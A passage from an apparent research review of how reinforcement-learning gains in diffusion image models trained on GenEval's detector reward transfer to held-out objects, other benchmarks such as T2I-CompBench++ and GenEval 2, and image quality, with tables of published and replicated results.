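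These objects were left out of only the reinforcement learning. The base model could already draw them, as its score of 0.64 shows, and the detector recognises all 20. The test measures whether training on objects such as dogs and ties improves pictures of others, such as zebras and benches. It does not measure whether the gains extend to objects outside the detector's 80 classes.

*Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) repeats the test and lists Flow-GRPO's result beside its own. Flow-GRPO scores 0.90 overall, followed by category scores of 1.00, 0.94, 0.86, 0.97 and 0.84. If these follow GenEval's usual order, they are for single object, two objects, counting, colours and position, which leaves about 0.8 for attribute binding. Position would then be 0.15 below the 0.99 that Flow-GRPO reaches when training covers all the objects, and counting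 would be 0.09 below its 0.95. The overall drop is smaller, at 0.05, because the scores for single objects and colours do not fall.

*dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger loss when it adapted Flow-GRPO to discrete flow models, which build a picture using a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary instead of continuous numbers. The score of its base model, FUDOKI, rose from 0.61 to 0.93 in ordinary GenEval training. When the model trained on 60 classes, with 20 held out, its score on the held-out classes rose from 0.560 to 0.772, and its position score rose from 0.325 to 0.715.

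FUDOKI gained 0.21 on held-out objects, two thirds of its ordinary gain of 0.32. SD3.5-M gained 0.26 on held-out objects, about four fifths of its ordinary gain. The base models and training methods differ, so two results aren't enough to explain why one gain transferred better. In both cases, most but not all of the gain carried over to new objects.

### Counting beyond four

Liu and colleagues also tested a model trained on GenEval's counts of two to four objects, using prompts that asked for five or six. Its success rate on these prompts rose from 0.13 before training to 0.48 after.

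That is almost four times the starting rate, but more than half the pictures are still wrong. The ordinary run removed 90% of the base model's failures on two to four objects, while training removed 40% of them on five or six.

The improvement shows that the model learned more than fixed layouts for two, three and four objects, but not that it learned to count in general. Training may also have taught it to draw objects of one kind apart from each other, so that the detector finds each one with high confidence. That would help with five handbags even if the model's use of the word "five" had not improved. Comparing how many objects the model draws for "five" and for "six" would help separate these explanations.

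### Two small training runs

Zhang and Liu trained two adapters of their own on a single graphics card and tested them during training. This let them check whether models improve equally quickly on familiar and unfamiliar objects, which can't be learned from a finished model. Both runs started from SD3.5-M and used Flow-GRPO's graded reward with prompts restricted to 60 classes. The group size was eight instead of 24, and each round had 64 images instead of 1,152.

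Run A trained on every skill in the file for 14,000 pictures, about as many as twelve rounds of the released configuration. On 256 prompts about the 20 held-out classes, its strict success rate rose from 0.46 to 0.53. On the 322 official prompts that were not in its training set, the rate rose from 0.51 to 0.56. The gain at this stage came entirely from the model more often drawing pictures it could already draw, and the improvement extended readily to the held-out objects.

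But none of the gain on held-out objects came from position, which stayed at 0.18. Counting rose from 0.55 to 0.65 and attribute binding from 0.30 to 0.42. An overall score would have shown good transfer and hidden the lack of progress on position.

Run B therefore trained on position prompts alone. Zhang and Liu tested it on 147 position prompts, which they grouped by how many of the two objects were in the training vocabulary. The vocabulary included both objects for 59 prompts, one for 39 and neither for 49. The table gives the success rate on all prompts in each group and, after the slash, on the group's zero-coverage prompts (13, 16 and 17 respectively).

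| Pictures drawn in training | Both objects practised | One held out | Both held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 / 0 | 0.14 / 0 | 0.17 / 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.01 | 0.25 / 0.04 |
| 44,000 | 0.30 / 0.14 | 0.25 / 0.03 | 0.25 / 0.06 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 / 0.23 | 0.33 / 0.05 | 0.31 / 0.09 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 / 0.45 | 0.38 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.14 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.12 | 0.42 / 0.13 |

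The groups improve together up to 26,000 pictures. After that, the model does better on prompts with two practised objects, and the gap is widest on the zero-coverage prompts. At 78,000 pictures, its success rate on these is 0.45 if it has practised both objects and 0.13 if at least one is held out. One held-out object slows progress about as much as two.

The gap between held-out and practised objects is smaller across all prompts than across only those the base model never solved, so the estimate of how well the training transfers depends on which prompts are counted. Across all prompts, the groups with held-out objects gained 0.23 to 0.24 after 78,000 pictures, about two thirds of the 0.36 gained with practised objects.

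#### Objects matter, exact prompts don't

Run B also provides a cleaner test of whether training on an exact prompt raises its score. Of the 59 prompts with two practised objects, 50 were in its training set and nine were not. The 50 started at 0.18 and the nine at 0.12. Both groups scored 0.53 after 78,000 pictures, and after 95,000 the nine scored 0.60 and the 50 scored 0.52. Nine prompts are too few to rule out a small benefit, but Zhang and Liu found no measurable benefit from having trained on a prompt.

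This makes sense because the model had far more practice at placing a dog than at placing a dog to the right of a tie. Run B drew about 12,000 groups from 10,777 distinct prompts, so it used each prompt roughly once, but each object name occurs in about 360 of those prompts.

The finding may not apply when training repeats a prompt many times, as it does with the 160 counting prompts. The comparison on the released checkpoint is better evidence in that case, and it showed a difference of at most 0.05.

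#### Could the gap be an accident?

The prompts with practised objects might have been easier. Zhang and Liu checked this with the released checkpoint, which had trained on all 80 classes. Its success rate is 0.94 on the 13 zero-coverage prompts with practised objects and 0.84 on the 33 others. The others are somewhat harder, but this difference of 0.10 explains only part of the 0.33 difference between the unrounded rates in Run B.

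They also assigned the 46 zero-coverage prompts to the two groups at random 100,000 times. At 78,000 pictures, fewer than one in 10,000 random assignments produced a gap as large as the real one, so the gap isn't due to which prompts happened to fall in which group. A second training run could still give a different result, since each run used only one seed.

A position prompt succeeds only if both objects appear and are arranged correctly. Practice with an object could improve either part, and Run B's published success rates don't separate the two. Zhang and Liu think the model learns to handle position words object by object. The model may instead have learned the words about equally well for all objects but drawn the practised ones more reliably.

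### Why the held-out tests seem to disagree

Liu and colleagues' result suggests that new objects make little difference to the score (0.90 with them, 0.95 without), but in Run B they make a large difference. The two results conflict less than they first appear to, because they come from different measurements taken after very different amounts of training.

Flow-GRPO's 0.90 is an average over six skills and over easy and hard prompts. Run A showed how such an average can rise without any improvement in position. That did not happen with Flow-GRPO. An overall 0.90 requires at least 0.40 on position even with perfect scores on the other five skills, and the published row implies about 0.84. But the average can't show how the model did on prompts that the base model never solved, where Run B's gap was widest.

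The runs differ even more in how many pictures they generated. Run B generated 95,000. If Flow-GRPO's 5,600 training steps are weight updates, with two in each round, then its ordinary run generated about 3.2 million, some 34 times as many. Run B's smaller groups also slowed the early stages, because the model can't learn where to put the objects from a group with no correct picture. If every position prompt had the base model's average success rate of 0.16, 25% of groups of eight would contain no correct picture, compared with 2% of groups of 24.

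The most likely explanation is that the model handles position better for the objects it has practised after a little training, and for most other objects only after much more. Flow-GRPO's score of 0.84 on position with held-out objects supports this, as it is twice Run B's.

It isn't certain, for two reasons. Run B's success rates hardly changed in any group between 78,000 and 95,000 pictures (Zhang and Liu don't know why), so nobody has observed the gap closing. Flow-GRPO's position score was also still lower on held-out objects than in the ordinary run. Repeating Zhang and Liu's measurements on a fully trained model with 20 classes held out would settle the question.

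### What familiar templates are worth

All of the tests with held-out objects and higher counts keep GenEval's sentence patterns. Two results give some idea of what happens without them.

Flow-GRPO's training file does not contain the single-object template, but the strict success rate on single-object prompts rose from 0.84 to 0.98. This is an easy case of transfer because many training prompts begin with "a photo of a bench", and most of the base model's failures were extra benches, which the reward penalises on every template.

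*PromptRL* is a harder case because it uses a language model to rewrite prompts. Its image generator scored 0.66 on GenEval's original wording before training and 0.83 after training only on rewritten prompts. It scored 0.94 when a quarter of the training pictures were generated from the original wording. So about 60% of the gain came without training on the original wording, although the rewritten prompts still described GenEval's scenes. The comparison is rough, because training with a smaller share of original wording gave a lower score than training with none.

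#### Template prompts in a captioned dataset

Template prompts can also raise a GenEval score by accident, without reinforcement learning. In *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models*, Xie, Darrell and colleagues (2025) found that about 7,000 of the roughly 60,000 image-caption pairs in the BLIP3o-60k dataset have captions that nearly duplicate GenEval's templates. The dataset's makers produced the images with GPT-4o's image generator.

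To measure the effect, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the dataset with and without these pairs. They also scored it on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts. Both scores are out of 100.

| Training data | GenEval | Change on DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All of BLIP3o-60k | 84.95 | – |
| Without the 7,000 pairs | 80.88 | +0.05 |

Removing 12% of the data lowered the model's GenEval score by four points and left its DPG-Bench score unchanged. If having less data in general had caused the drop, the DPG-Bench score should have fallen too. The removed pairs therefore helped the model with prompts like GenEval's but not with long descriptions.

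The team's own training method, which provides a further check, trains a model to rebuild a picture from the encoding that the model's image-reading part makes of it, without using captions. With the full dataset, the model trained this way scored 85.21 on GenEval, and removing the 7,000 pairs lowered its score by only 0.45. Both this model and the fine-tuned model lost the same pictures, which suggests that the fine-tuned model was affected mainly by losing the pairing of template sentences with suitable pictures. Xie and colleagues present this robustness as an advantage of their method, so an independent repeat would be welcome.

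Xie and colleagues call this "GenEval template leakage". *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter definition, under which it would count as leakage only if the pairs include actual test prompts, and otherwise as training on similar data. Either way, someone comparing two models' GenEval scores may not know that one was trained on the test's prompts or similar ones, which alone can produce a four-point lead.

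The four points can't simply be subtracted from Flow-GRPO's gain of 32, because about one pair in eight in BLIP3o-60k follows a GenEval template, while every prompt in Flow-GRPO's file does. BLIP3o-60k also provides finished pictures to imitate, whereas Flow-GRPO scores the model's own attempts. Still, a test modeled on Xie and colleagues' experiment could isolate the effect of the templates in Flow-GRPO. It would keep the detector's reward and the same objects, but use free wording for every training prompt, and measure how far the score on the official prompts falls.

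### The same detector throughout

Flow-GRPO's held-out tests and all of Zhang and Liu's comparisons use the same detector that supplied the training reward. Leaving zebras out of the training prompts doesn't change how the detector scores a picture of a zebra. If a model had learned a style that makes objects easy for the detector to recognize, such as placing them well apart on a plain background, that style would also raise its score on new objects and higher counts.

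Some developers avoid this overlap. *AR-GRPO* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to generators that produce a picture token by token, uses GenEval as a test but leaves GenEval's rewards out of training. It attributes Flow-GRPO's better results on position, attribute binding and multiple objects to "benchmark-targeted" rewards.

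## Does the gain carry over to other benchmarks?

Part of the gain carries over. The model that Flow-GRPO trained with GenEval's detector also scores higher on T2I-CompBench++, which uses different prompts, objects and scoring methods. Its score there rises a lot for object position, rises much less for counting and colour, and falls slightly for texture. The main papers on GenEval-trained models report no scores on benchmarks with longer prompts, so the evidence there is indirect.

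### T2I-CompBench++

Huang, Duan, Sun and colleagues (2025) presented the benchmark in *T2I-CompBench++*. It covers eight kinds of prompt, and the judge depends on the kind.

The program scores colour, shape and texture using BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. It splits a prompt such as "a green bench and a red car" into one question about the bench and one about the car, then multiplies the probabilities that BLIP assigns to "yes".

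Scoring for 2D-spatial, 3D-spatial and numeracy prompts uses an object detector called UniDet, which draws a box around each object it finds. For a 2D-spatial prompt such as "a dog on the left of a chair", a program compares the centres of the dog's and chair's boxes and checks that the boxes overlap little. For relations like "next to", it uses the distance between the centres. For a 3D-spatial prompt ("in front of", "behind"), a second network estimates how far away each object is. For a numeracy prompt, the program counts the detected objects.

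Non-spatial prompts describe actions, such as a person playing with a dog. Their score is the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt.

*Flow-GRPO* gives results for seven of the eight kinds, using the same weights that scored 0.95 on GenEval. The last column of the table, computed from those results, shows how much of the gap between the base model's score and a perfect 1 the training removed.

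| Dimension | Judge | Before | After | Change | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D-spatial | Detector | 0.285 | 0.545 | +0.260 | 36% |
| Numeracy | Detector | 0.593 | 0.675 | +0.082 | 20% |
| 3D-spatial | Detector and depth network | 0.374 | 0.447 | +0.073 | 12% |
| Shape | BLIP | 0.567 | 0.613 | +0.046 | 11% |
| Colour | BLIP | 0.799 | 0.838 | +0.039 | 19% |
| Non-spatial | CLIP | 0.315 | 0.320 | +0.005 | – |
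| Texture | BLIP | 0.734 | 0.724 | −0.010 | −4% |

The missing eighth kind consists of complex prompts, which combine several attributes and relations and would have been the hardest test of transfer.

The non-spatial score, a CLIP similarity, rises only slightly, to 0.3195, but this score varies little between models. SD3.5-M, FLUX.1-dev and Janus-Pro-7B all score between 0.3127 and 0.3146, so the rise is more than twice the spread among them.

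#### Is it the judge or the skill?

The three largest gains are all on dimensions that a detector scores, as in GenEval. They average 0.14, while the three dimensions that BLIP scores gained 0.02 on average. We would expect this pattern if training had taught the model to draw pictures that detectors in general parse easily. The detector used here, UniDet, is not the one that supplied the reward, but both were trained partly on MS COCO photographs, so a style that one parses easily may also be easy for the other.

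The shares of the shortfall seem to depend more on how similar a skill is to the training task than on the type of judge. Position, counting and colour, which GenEval's reward trains, have the three highest shares (36%, 20% and 19%), while depth, shape and texture, which appear in no GenEval template, have the three lowest. Counting and colour improved by almost the same share, although a detector judges one and BLIP the other. This evidence is tentative because it rests on six numbers from a single trained model, and the judges' scales may not be comparable.

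The 3D-spatial score rose even though no training prompt mentions depth. Zhang and Liu found that the model draws both requested objects in GenEval's position prompts far more often after training. A 3D-spatial prompt also names two objects, and an image fails if either is missing, so the model could score higher without having learned anything about "in front of" or "behind". The same effect probably accounts for part of the 2D-spatial gain. Scoring objects and arrangement separately on T2I-CompBench++, as Zhang and Liu did for GenEval, would show how much.

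#### A high GenEval score is no guarantee

Janus-Pro-7B shows that a model can do well on GenEval but poorly on T2I-CompBench++. The first two columns of scores are from GenEval, and the other two are from T2I-CompBench++.

| Model | GenEval score | GenEval position | 2D-spatial | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.157 | 0.515 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.286 | 0.741 |
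| SD3.5-M | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.285 | 0.799 |
| SD3.5-M after Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.545 | 0.838 |

Janus-Pro-7B scores far higher than untrained SD3.5-M on GenEval but lower on all seven T2I-CompBench++ dimensions in *Flow-GRPO*'s table. Some of these figures may come from different test settings, but settings alone are unlikely to explain the gap between Janus-Pro-7B's 0.79 on GenEval's position test and its 0.157 on T2I-CompBench++'s 2D-spatial test. In contrast, Flow-GRPO's training raised SD3.5-M's scores on both tests and nearly doubled its 2D-spatial score.

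### Does longer training spoil the transfer?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OP-GRPO*, give some evidence against the possibility that a model trained on one narrow reward improves elsewhere at first and then loses those improvements as it specialises. They trained SD3.5-M on the same GenEval task with a method that reuses good pictures. Flow-GRPO discards each round's pictures after the update, whereas OP-GRPO stores the best ones and, for some prompts, uses a stored picture as one member of the group. It then corrects the update because that picture was generated with older weights.

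Zhang and colleagues tested intermediate and final checkpoints of both methods on T2I-CompBench++. The GenEval scores in the intermediate rows are from training step 1,020, and the scores in the other columns are probably from the same checkpoints.

| Model | GenEval | 2D-spatial | Numeracy | Colour | Mean of six dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | 0.63 | 0.283 | 0.595 | 0.796 | 0.489 |
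| Flow-GRPO, intermediate | 0.68 | 0.412 | 0.644 | 0.769 | 0.520 |
| OP-GRPO, intermediate | 0.88 | 0.498 | 0.660 | 0.824 | 0.557 |
| Flow-GRPO, best | 0.95 | 0.545 | 0.675 | 0.838 | 0.573 |
| OP-GRPO, best | 0.96 | 0.550 | 0.682 | 0.845 | 0.579 |

(The paper prints a mean of 0.567 for OP-GRPO's intermediate checkpoint, but its six scores average 0.557.)

The mean rises with the GenEval score across the whole range. The cleanest comparison is between OP-GRPO's own two checkpoints, where all six dimensions rose slightly. Further specialisation, up to a GenEval score of 0.96, therefore did not undo the transfer.

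The intermediate Flow-GRPO checkpoint has an odd set of scores. It has half of the final 2D-spatial gain, but its GenEval score has risen by only 0.05. Its colour score is lower than the base model's, although the final model's is higher. The model may have improved on relations and lost some colour accuracy before recovering it, or the two sets of scores may come from different weights.

OP-GRPO's results are a less independent check than they look. The best Flow-GRPO row matches the Flow-GRPO paper's figures in all six dimensions after rounding, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied it. The base model's scores differ from that paper's by up to 0.003 and look like new measurements. The table also omits texture, the only dimension on which Flow-GRPO had lowered the score.

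A model that learns from several rewards can avoid the loss on texture. In *Flow-OPD*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with specialist models, each trained with Flow-GRPO on a different reward: GenEval, legible text, human preference or image quality. A new student model then generated its own images. At each denoising step, it learned to match the velocity predicted by the specialist for that prompt, while a penalty kept it close to the image-quality specialist.

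The student scored 0.93 on GenEval. On T2I-CompBench++, it scored 0.830 for colour, 0.629 for shape, 0.745 for texture, 0.457 for 3D-spatial and 0.684 for numeracy. Of these, only the colour score is lower than that of the model trained on GenEval alone, and the texture score is higher than the base model's 0.734. On complex prompts, the student scored 0.394, slightly above the base model's 0.380, but this gain can't be attributed to GenEval's reward because three other specialists also contributed.

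### GenEval 2 and the missing tests

T2I-CompBench++ still uses fairly short prompts. Kamath, Chang, Krishna and colleagues (2025) designed *GenEval 2* as a harder successor to GenEval, with 800 prompts, including "a plastic horse under a glass raccoon". A detector limited to MS COCO's classes has no label for a raccoon, and GenEval has no templates for materials.

According to *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026), GenEval 2 breaks each prompt into three to ten "atoms", with a median of 6.5. An atom is a fact that can be checked separately, such as the presence of an object, its number, an attribute, an action or a spatial relation. GenEval's position prompts contain three atoms (two objects and one relation).

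The judge is Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, meaning a language model that can also read pictures. It receives the picture and one question per atom. A method called Soft-TIFA then adds up the probabilities that the judge gives to all accepted forms of the right answer. If the right answer is five, for example, the forms include "five" and "5". The score for an atom $k$ is therefore

$$s_k = \sum_{v \in V_k} P(v \mid \text{picture}, \text{question}_k),$$

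where $V_k$ is the set of accepted answers. A judge that is 70% sure gives 0.7, so the score reflects its doubts, unlike GenEval's verdict.

The atom scores can be combined with an arithmetic mean, which gives partial credit for each atom, or a geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of the product of the $n$ scores. One clear failure lowers the geometric mean a lot. If a picture scores 1 on five atoms and 0.01 on a sixth, its arithmetic mean is 0.84 and its geometric mean is 0.46.

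A model's GenEval 2 score depends heavily on which mean is reported. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives Qwen-Image-2512 an arithmetic mean of 78.3 out of 100 and a geometric mean of 31.8. Yu and Lu list the same model at 78.0, which must be the arithmetic mean. SD3.5-M has a geometric mean of only 19.6 on half of the prompts.

A GenEval 2 score for the GenEval-trained checkpoint would be a strong test of whether the gain carries over, because GenEval 2 differs from the training setup in prompt length, vocabulary and judge. The main results of *Flow-GRPO*, *OP-GRPO*, *Flow-OPD*, *CAST* and *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* don't include one. They also don't include scores on GenEval++, DPG-Bench, TIIF-Bench, UniGenBench or OneIG-Bench for a model trained only on GenEval's reward. Those five benchmarks all use question-answering models as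 judges. Anyone with a graphics card could fill most of these gaps by testing the public checkpoint.

#### What happens when GenEval 2 supplies the reward

*CAST* comes closest to such a test, but in the reverse direction. Yu and Lu applied Flow-GRPO to two stronger models, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512, once with a preference reward and once with GenEval 2's scoring as the reward. The training prompts did not overlap with the benchmark's.

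| Training of the model | FLUX.2-dev, GenEval 2 | Qwen-Image-2512, GenEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Flow-GRPO, preference reward | 81.9 | 77.9 |
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval 2 reward | 84.5 | 79.6 |
| CAST | 86.0 | 80.8 |

Only the reward that matches the test raised the score, and the gains were small. But each run generated only 2,048 pictures, fewer than the released Flow-GRPO configuration generates in two rounds, so these results are weak evidence of what longer training could achieve.

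CAST computes a separate advantage for every atom and applies it mainly to the part of the picture where the judge found the evidence. With the same number of pictures, it gained about twice as much as Flow-GRPO on FLUX.2-dev. Flow-GRPO uses a single number for the whole picture, including when it trains on GenEval, so the model has less to learn from when a prompt contains many facts.

Scores for individual skills also changed differently than in GenEval training. With the GenEval 2 reward, Flow-GRPO raised Qwen-Image-2512's counting score from 67.1 to 70.5, but the model's position score fell from 59.6 to 58.6. The large position gain SD3.5-M made when trained with GenEval's reward may therefore depend on the base model, the length of training or GenEval's simple two-object prompts.

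### Text and human preference

Fang and colleagues tested transfer to less similar tasks. They used the public Flow-GRPO checkpoints as specialists and measured each on the others' tasks. The text score measures how closely the lettering on a sign matches the requested string. Scores from the preference model PickScore vary little between pictures, so a change of 1 is large. The DeQA model rates image quality.

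| Reward in training | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SD3.5-M) | 0.63 | 0.59 | 21.64 |
| GenEval's detector | 0.94 | 0.65 | 21.53 |
| Text reader | 0.64 | 0.92 | 21.69 |
| DeQA and PickScore together | 0.64 | 0.66 | 23.02 |
| PickScore | 0.51 | 0.69 | 23.19 |

Training on GenEval's reward raised text accuracy by 0.06, about 18% of the gain from training on text itself, even though no GenEval prompt asks for lettering. But every reward in the table raised text accuracy by at least that much, including the two that have nothing to do with objects or counts. The improvement may come from reinforcement learning in general, which may make signs cleaner or more prominent, rather than from anything specific to GenEval.

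PickScore fell by 0.11, while training on PickScore raised it by 1.55. Preference by this measure was therefore almost unaffected. (How the GenEval-trained model does on measures of image quality is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

Fang and colleagues conclude that training on a single reward severely damages other abilities. Their figures support this for the model trained only on PickScore, whose GenEval score fell by 0.12, but not for the model trained only on GenEval.

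They also found that a model can easily lose its GenEval gain when it also trains on other rewards. The score was 0.94 with GenEval's reward alone, 0.89 after they added the text reward, 0.82 after they added PickScore, and 0.73 after they added DeQA, a loss of two thirds of the gain. But *PromptRL* reported a drop of only 0.04 when training on three rewards at once, so the loss depends on the method and the mix of rewards.

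### How far do other rewards raise GenEval?

When *Flow-OPD* trained specialist models with other rewards, training on text raised the GenEval score by only 0.01, and training on PickScore lowered it. This suggests that the large GenEval gain is not a general improvement in following prompts.

Fang and colleagues trained one specialist with DeQA and PickScore together as rewards, but without the detector's reward. They used three sets of prompts, which apparently include GenEval's training prompts. The specialist's GenEval score rose by 0.01. Training on the templates therefore seems to do very little unless the reward depends on whether the image shows what the prompt specifies.

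Preference scores are a poor substitute for such a check. Yu and Lu compared PickScore with GenEval 2's scoring on 307,772 pictures from four recent models. Among pairs of pictures made from the same prompt, both measures gave the higher score to the same picture in 52.5% to 56.7% of cases, depending on the model, and chance would give 50%. Training on PickScore therefore barely favours the picture with the right objects and relations.

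*AR-GRPO* tried a broader reward on LlamaGen-XL, a token-by-token generator with 775 million parameters. The reward adds four scores: CLIP similarity, the score from a second preference model (HPSv2), a measure of technical image quality, and a vision-language model's rating of realism.

| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.750 | 0.791 |
| Two objects | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Counting | 0.197 | 0.228 |
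| Colours | 0.550 | 0.593 |
| Position | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Attribute binding | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| GenEval score | 0.306 | 0.324 |

The total gain of 0.018 could be due to chance, since with four pictures per prompt the difference between two such scores has a 95% range of up to about ±0.023. Position and attribute binding did not improve, although both rose a lot when SD3.5-M was trained with GenEval's own reward. LlamaGen-XL may have been too weak at these two skills to produce successes that training could reinforce.

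The result also depends on the whole mix of rewards. The GenEval score fell to 0.225 without the CLIP and HPSv2 part, 0.254 without the image-quality part, and 0.260 without the realism part. All three scores are well below the untrained model's 0.306, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A general reward can easily make a model worse at drawing what the prompt asks for.

#### A critic that names the mistake

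Li and colleagues got the largest GenEval gain from another kind of feedback by giving the model corrections instead of scores. A vision-language model identifies the mistake in each failed picture, for example three monkeys instead of four. It also writes a fuller description of the scene with a blank for the number. The program fills the blank once with "four" and once with "three", and computes the image model's velocity for each version. The difference between the two velocities points from the mistake towards the correction, and training shifts the model in that direction for the original prompt. The rest of the description is the same in both versions, so most of its influence cancels out.

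Li and colleagues trained on 400 GenEval 2 prompts and tested on the other 400. They also tested the same weights on GenEval and on the general-object part of OneIG-Bench, whose prompts describe richer scenes. The table gives SD3.5-M's scores out of 100. The third row is for a simpler variant that swaps "four" and "three" in the user's own short prompt without adding a scene.

| Training | GenEval 2 (geometric mean) | GenEval | OneIG-Bench |
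|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 67.3 | 73.1 |
| Correction within a full scene | 30.7 | 74.1 | 76.1 |
| Correction within the short prompt | 24.8 | 72.1 | 72.6 |

Correction within a full scene raised GenEval by 6.8 points without using GenEval's detector, about a fifth of the 32 points that Flow-GRPO gained by training on the detector directly. This makes it less plausible that such gains are purely specific to the detector, since a vision-language model's advice also leads to pictures that the detector accepts more often. The transfer was easier because GenEval 2's prompts, like GenEval's, are short and templated. GenEval gains were smaller on the two other models Li and colleagues tested, at 3.4 points for Qwen-Image-2512 and 1.1 points for FLUX.2-klein.

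Results from the variant with short prompts suggest that a higher GenEval score may not reflect general progress. The variant raised SD3.5-M's GenEval score by 4.8 points but lowered its OneIG-Bench score by 0.5. On Qwen-Image-2512, it beat the full method on GenEval (77.9 against 77.3) but gained only 0.1 on OneIG-Bench. Li and colleagues attribute this to the short templates that GenEval and GenEval 2 share. Models trained on GenEval's own reward have learned only from short templates, so their gains may not carry over to prompts that describe a whole scene.

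### How much of the gain survives?

Flow-GRPO's results allow a rough comparison across three tests, each less like the training task than the one before: the ordinary GenEval test, the test on held-out object classes, and T2I-CompBench++, which has its own wording, objects and scoring methods. Each figure is the share of the base model's shortfall that training removed.

| Test | Position | Counting | Colours of two objects |
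|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, practised objects | 99% | 90% | 71% |
| GenEval, held-out objects | 78% | 70% | 57% |
| T2I-CompBench++ | 36% | 20% | 19% |

Reinforcement learning removes most of the shortfall in each skill on GenEval. When only the objects are new, the share removed is 14 to 21 percentage points lower. On T2I-CompBench++ it falls by another 38 to 50 points, to between a fifth and just over a third.

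Part of that second drop comes from the benchmark itself. T2I-CompBench++ includes harder prompts, such as those with numbers above four, and its judges may give a perfectly correct picture less than 1. The success rate on 2D-spatial prompts could therefore be higher than the score of 0.545. The judge, the vocabulary and the wording also change together, so the table can't show which of them matters most. Scoring the trained model's GenEval pictures with UniDet and BLIP would isolate the effect of the judge, and selecting the T2I-CompBench++ prompts that name only MS COCO objects would isolate that of the vocabulary.

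## What does the gain cost in image quality and variety?

Flow-GRPO released two models trained on GenEval's reward, one with a KL penalty and one without, and both score 0.95. The penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the base model, kept image quality close to its starting level. The model trained without it produces visibly worse images. Both models produce less varied images than the base model, and different seeds often give nearly the same composition.

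### Equal scores, unequal pictures

*Flow-GRPO* compares the two models on DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts of many kinds, using five automatic ratings.

| Measure | Base model | With the KL penalty | Without the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval score | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 5.25 | 4.93 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.51 | 2.94 |
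| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.37 | 21.16 |

DeQA is a language model that takes pictures as input and rates how much distortion, damaged texture and similar flaws spoil them. The aesthetic score predicts how attractive a picture is by applying a linear formula to its CLIP vector. ImageReward, UnifiedReward and PickScore are preference models, which predict which pictures people would choose over others. ImageReward's score, for example, reflects fit to the prompt, visual fidelity and harmlessness.

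With the penalty, the two ratings that measure only appearance fall slightly, DeQA by 0.06 and the aesthetic score by 0.14. Scores from the three preference models rise slightly, probably because they also reflect how well an image matches the prompt, which training improved. Without the penalty, every rating falls. DeQA drops by 1.30 on a five-point scale, and ImageReward drops by half.

This difference doesn't affect the GenEval score, because the scoring rule doesn't include how good a picture looks. A score of 0.95 or 0.97 therefore can't be used to tell what a training method did to image quality.

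### Does the penalty only delay the damage?

*Flow-GRPO* states in its abstract that "very little reward hacking occurred", where reward hacking means gaining a higher reward by lowering quality or variety. The ratings support this for quality, provided the model is trained with the penalty. But the paper's limitations section says that the penalty requires longer training and that reward hacking still occurs on certain prompts.

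The penalty slows training, but Flow-GRPO concludes from its training curves that it does more than stopping an unpenalised run early would. A run stopped early keeps its quality but has a lower score, whereas the penalised run eventually reaches the same score as the unpenalised one with its quality nearly intact. The penalty's weight was tuned to keep the divergence from the base model small and nearly constant during training.

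He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained SD3.5-M on the same GenEval task in *GARDO*. Four of them had also worked on Flow-GRPO, so this is only partly an independent check. After 2,000 steps without the penalty, their model scored 0.95 on GenEval, but its aesthetic score had fallen from 5.07 to 4.80, its ImageReward from 0.83 to 0.73, and its score on HPSv3, another preference model, from 9.70 to 6.73. The pictures were noisy, with blurred backgrounds and ripples along edges. The aesthetic score and ImageReward fell in both papers, though by less in *GARDO*.

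A run with a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.01$) reached only 0.81 on GenEval after the same 2,000 steps, with all three quality scores above the base model's. This run alone can't settle the question of early stopping, because a lower GenEval score normally comes with less damage. The team's results with DiffusionNFT, the method that needs no stochastic sampler, are more informative because they include a longer penalised run. The last column measures how much images generated from the same prompt differ.

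| DiffusionNFT training | Steps | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SD3.5-M) | – | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Without the penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 0.62 | 5.66 | 11.8 |
| With the penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 1.14 | 11.51 | 13.9 |
| With the penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 0.89 | 10.04 | 13.7 |

At 1,200 steps, the penalised model scores nearly as high on GenEval as the unpenalised one, and its HPSv3 score is far higher (10.04 against 5.66). So here too the penalty does more than delay the damage. But with this method it doesn't stop the damage, since all three quality scores fell between 400 and 1,200 steps while the GenEval score rose. Further training might have lowered quality more.

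The penalty also slows the learning of new abilities. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the base model got right 1% of the time. After 2,000 steps, the success rate at ten objects was 28% without a penalty, 27% with a weight of 0.01, and 9% with 0.04, the weight Flow-GRPO uses for GenEval. The model with the highest weight also scored lowest on the counts used in training, at 41% against 77% without a penalty, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

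### Pictures of one prompt become more alike

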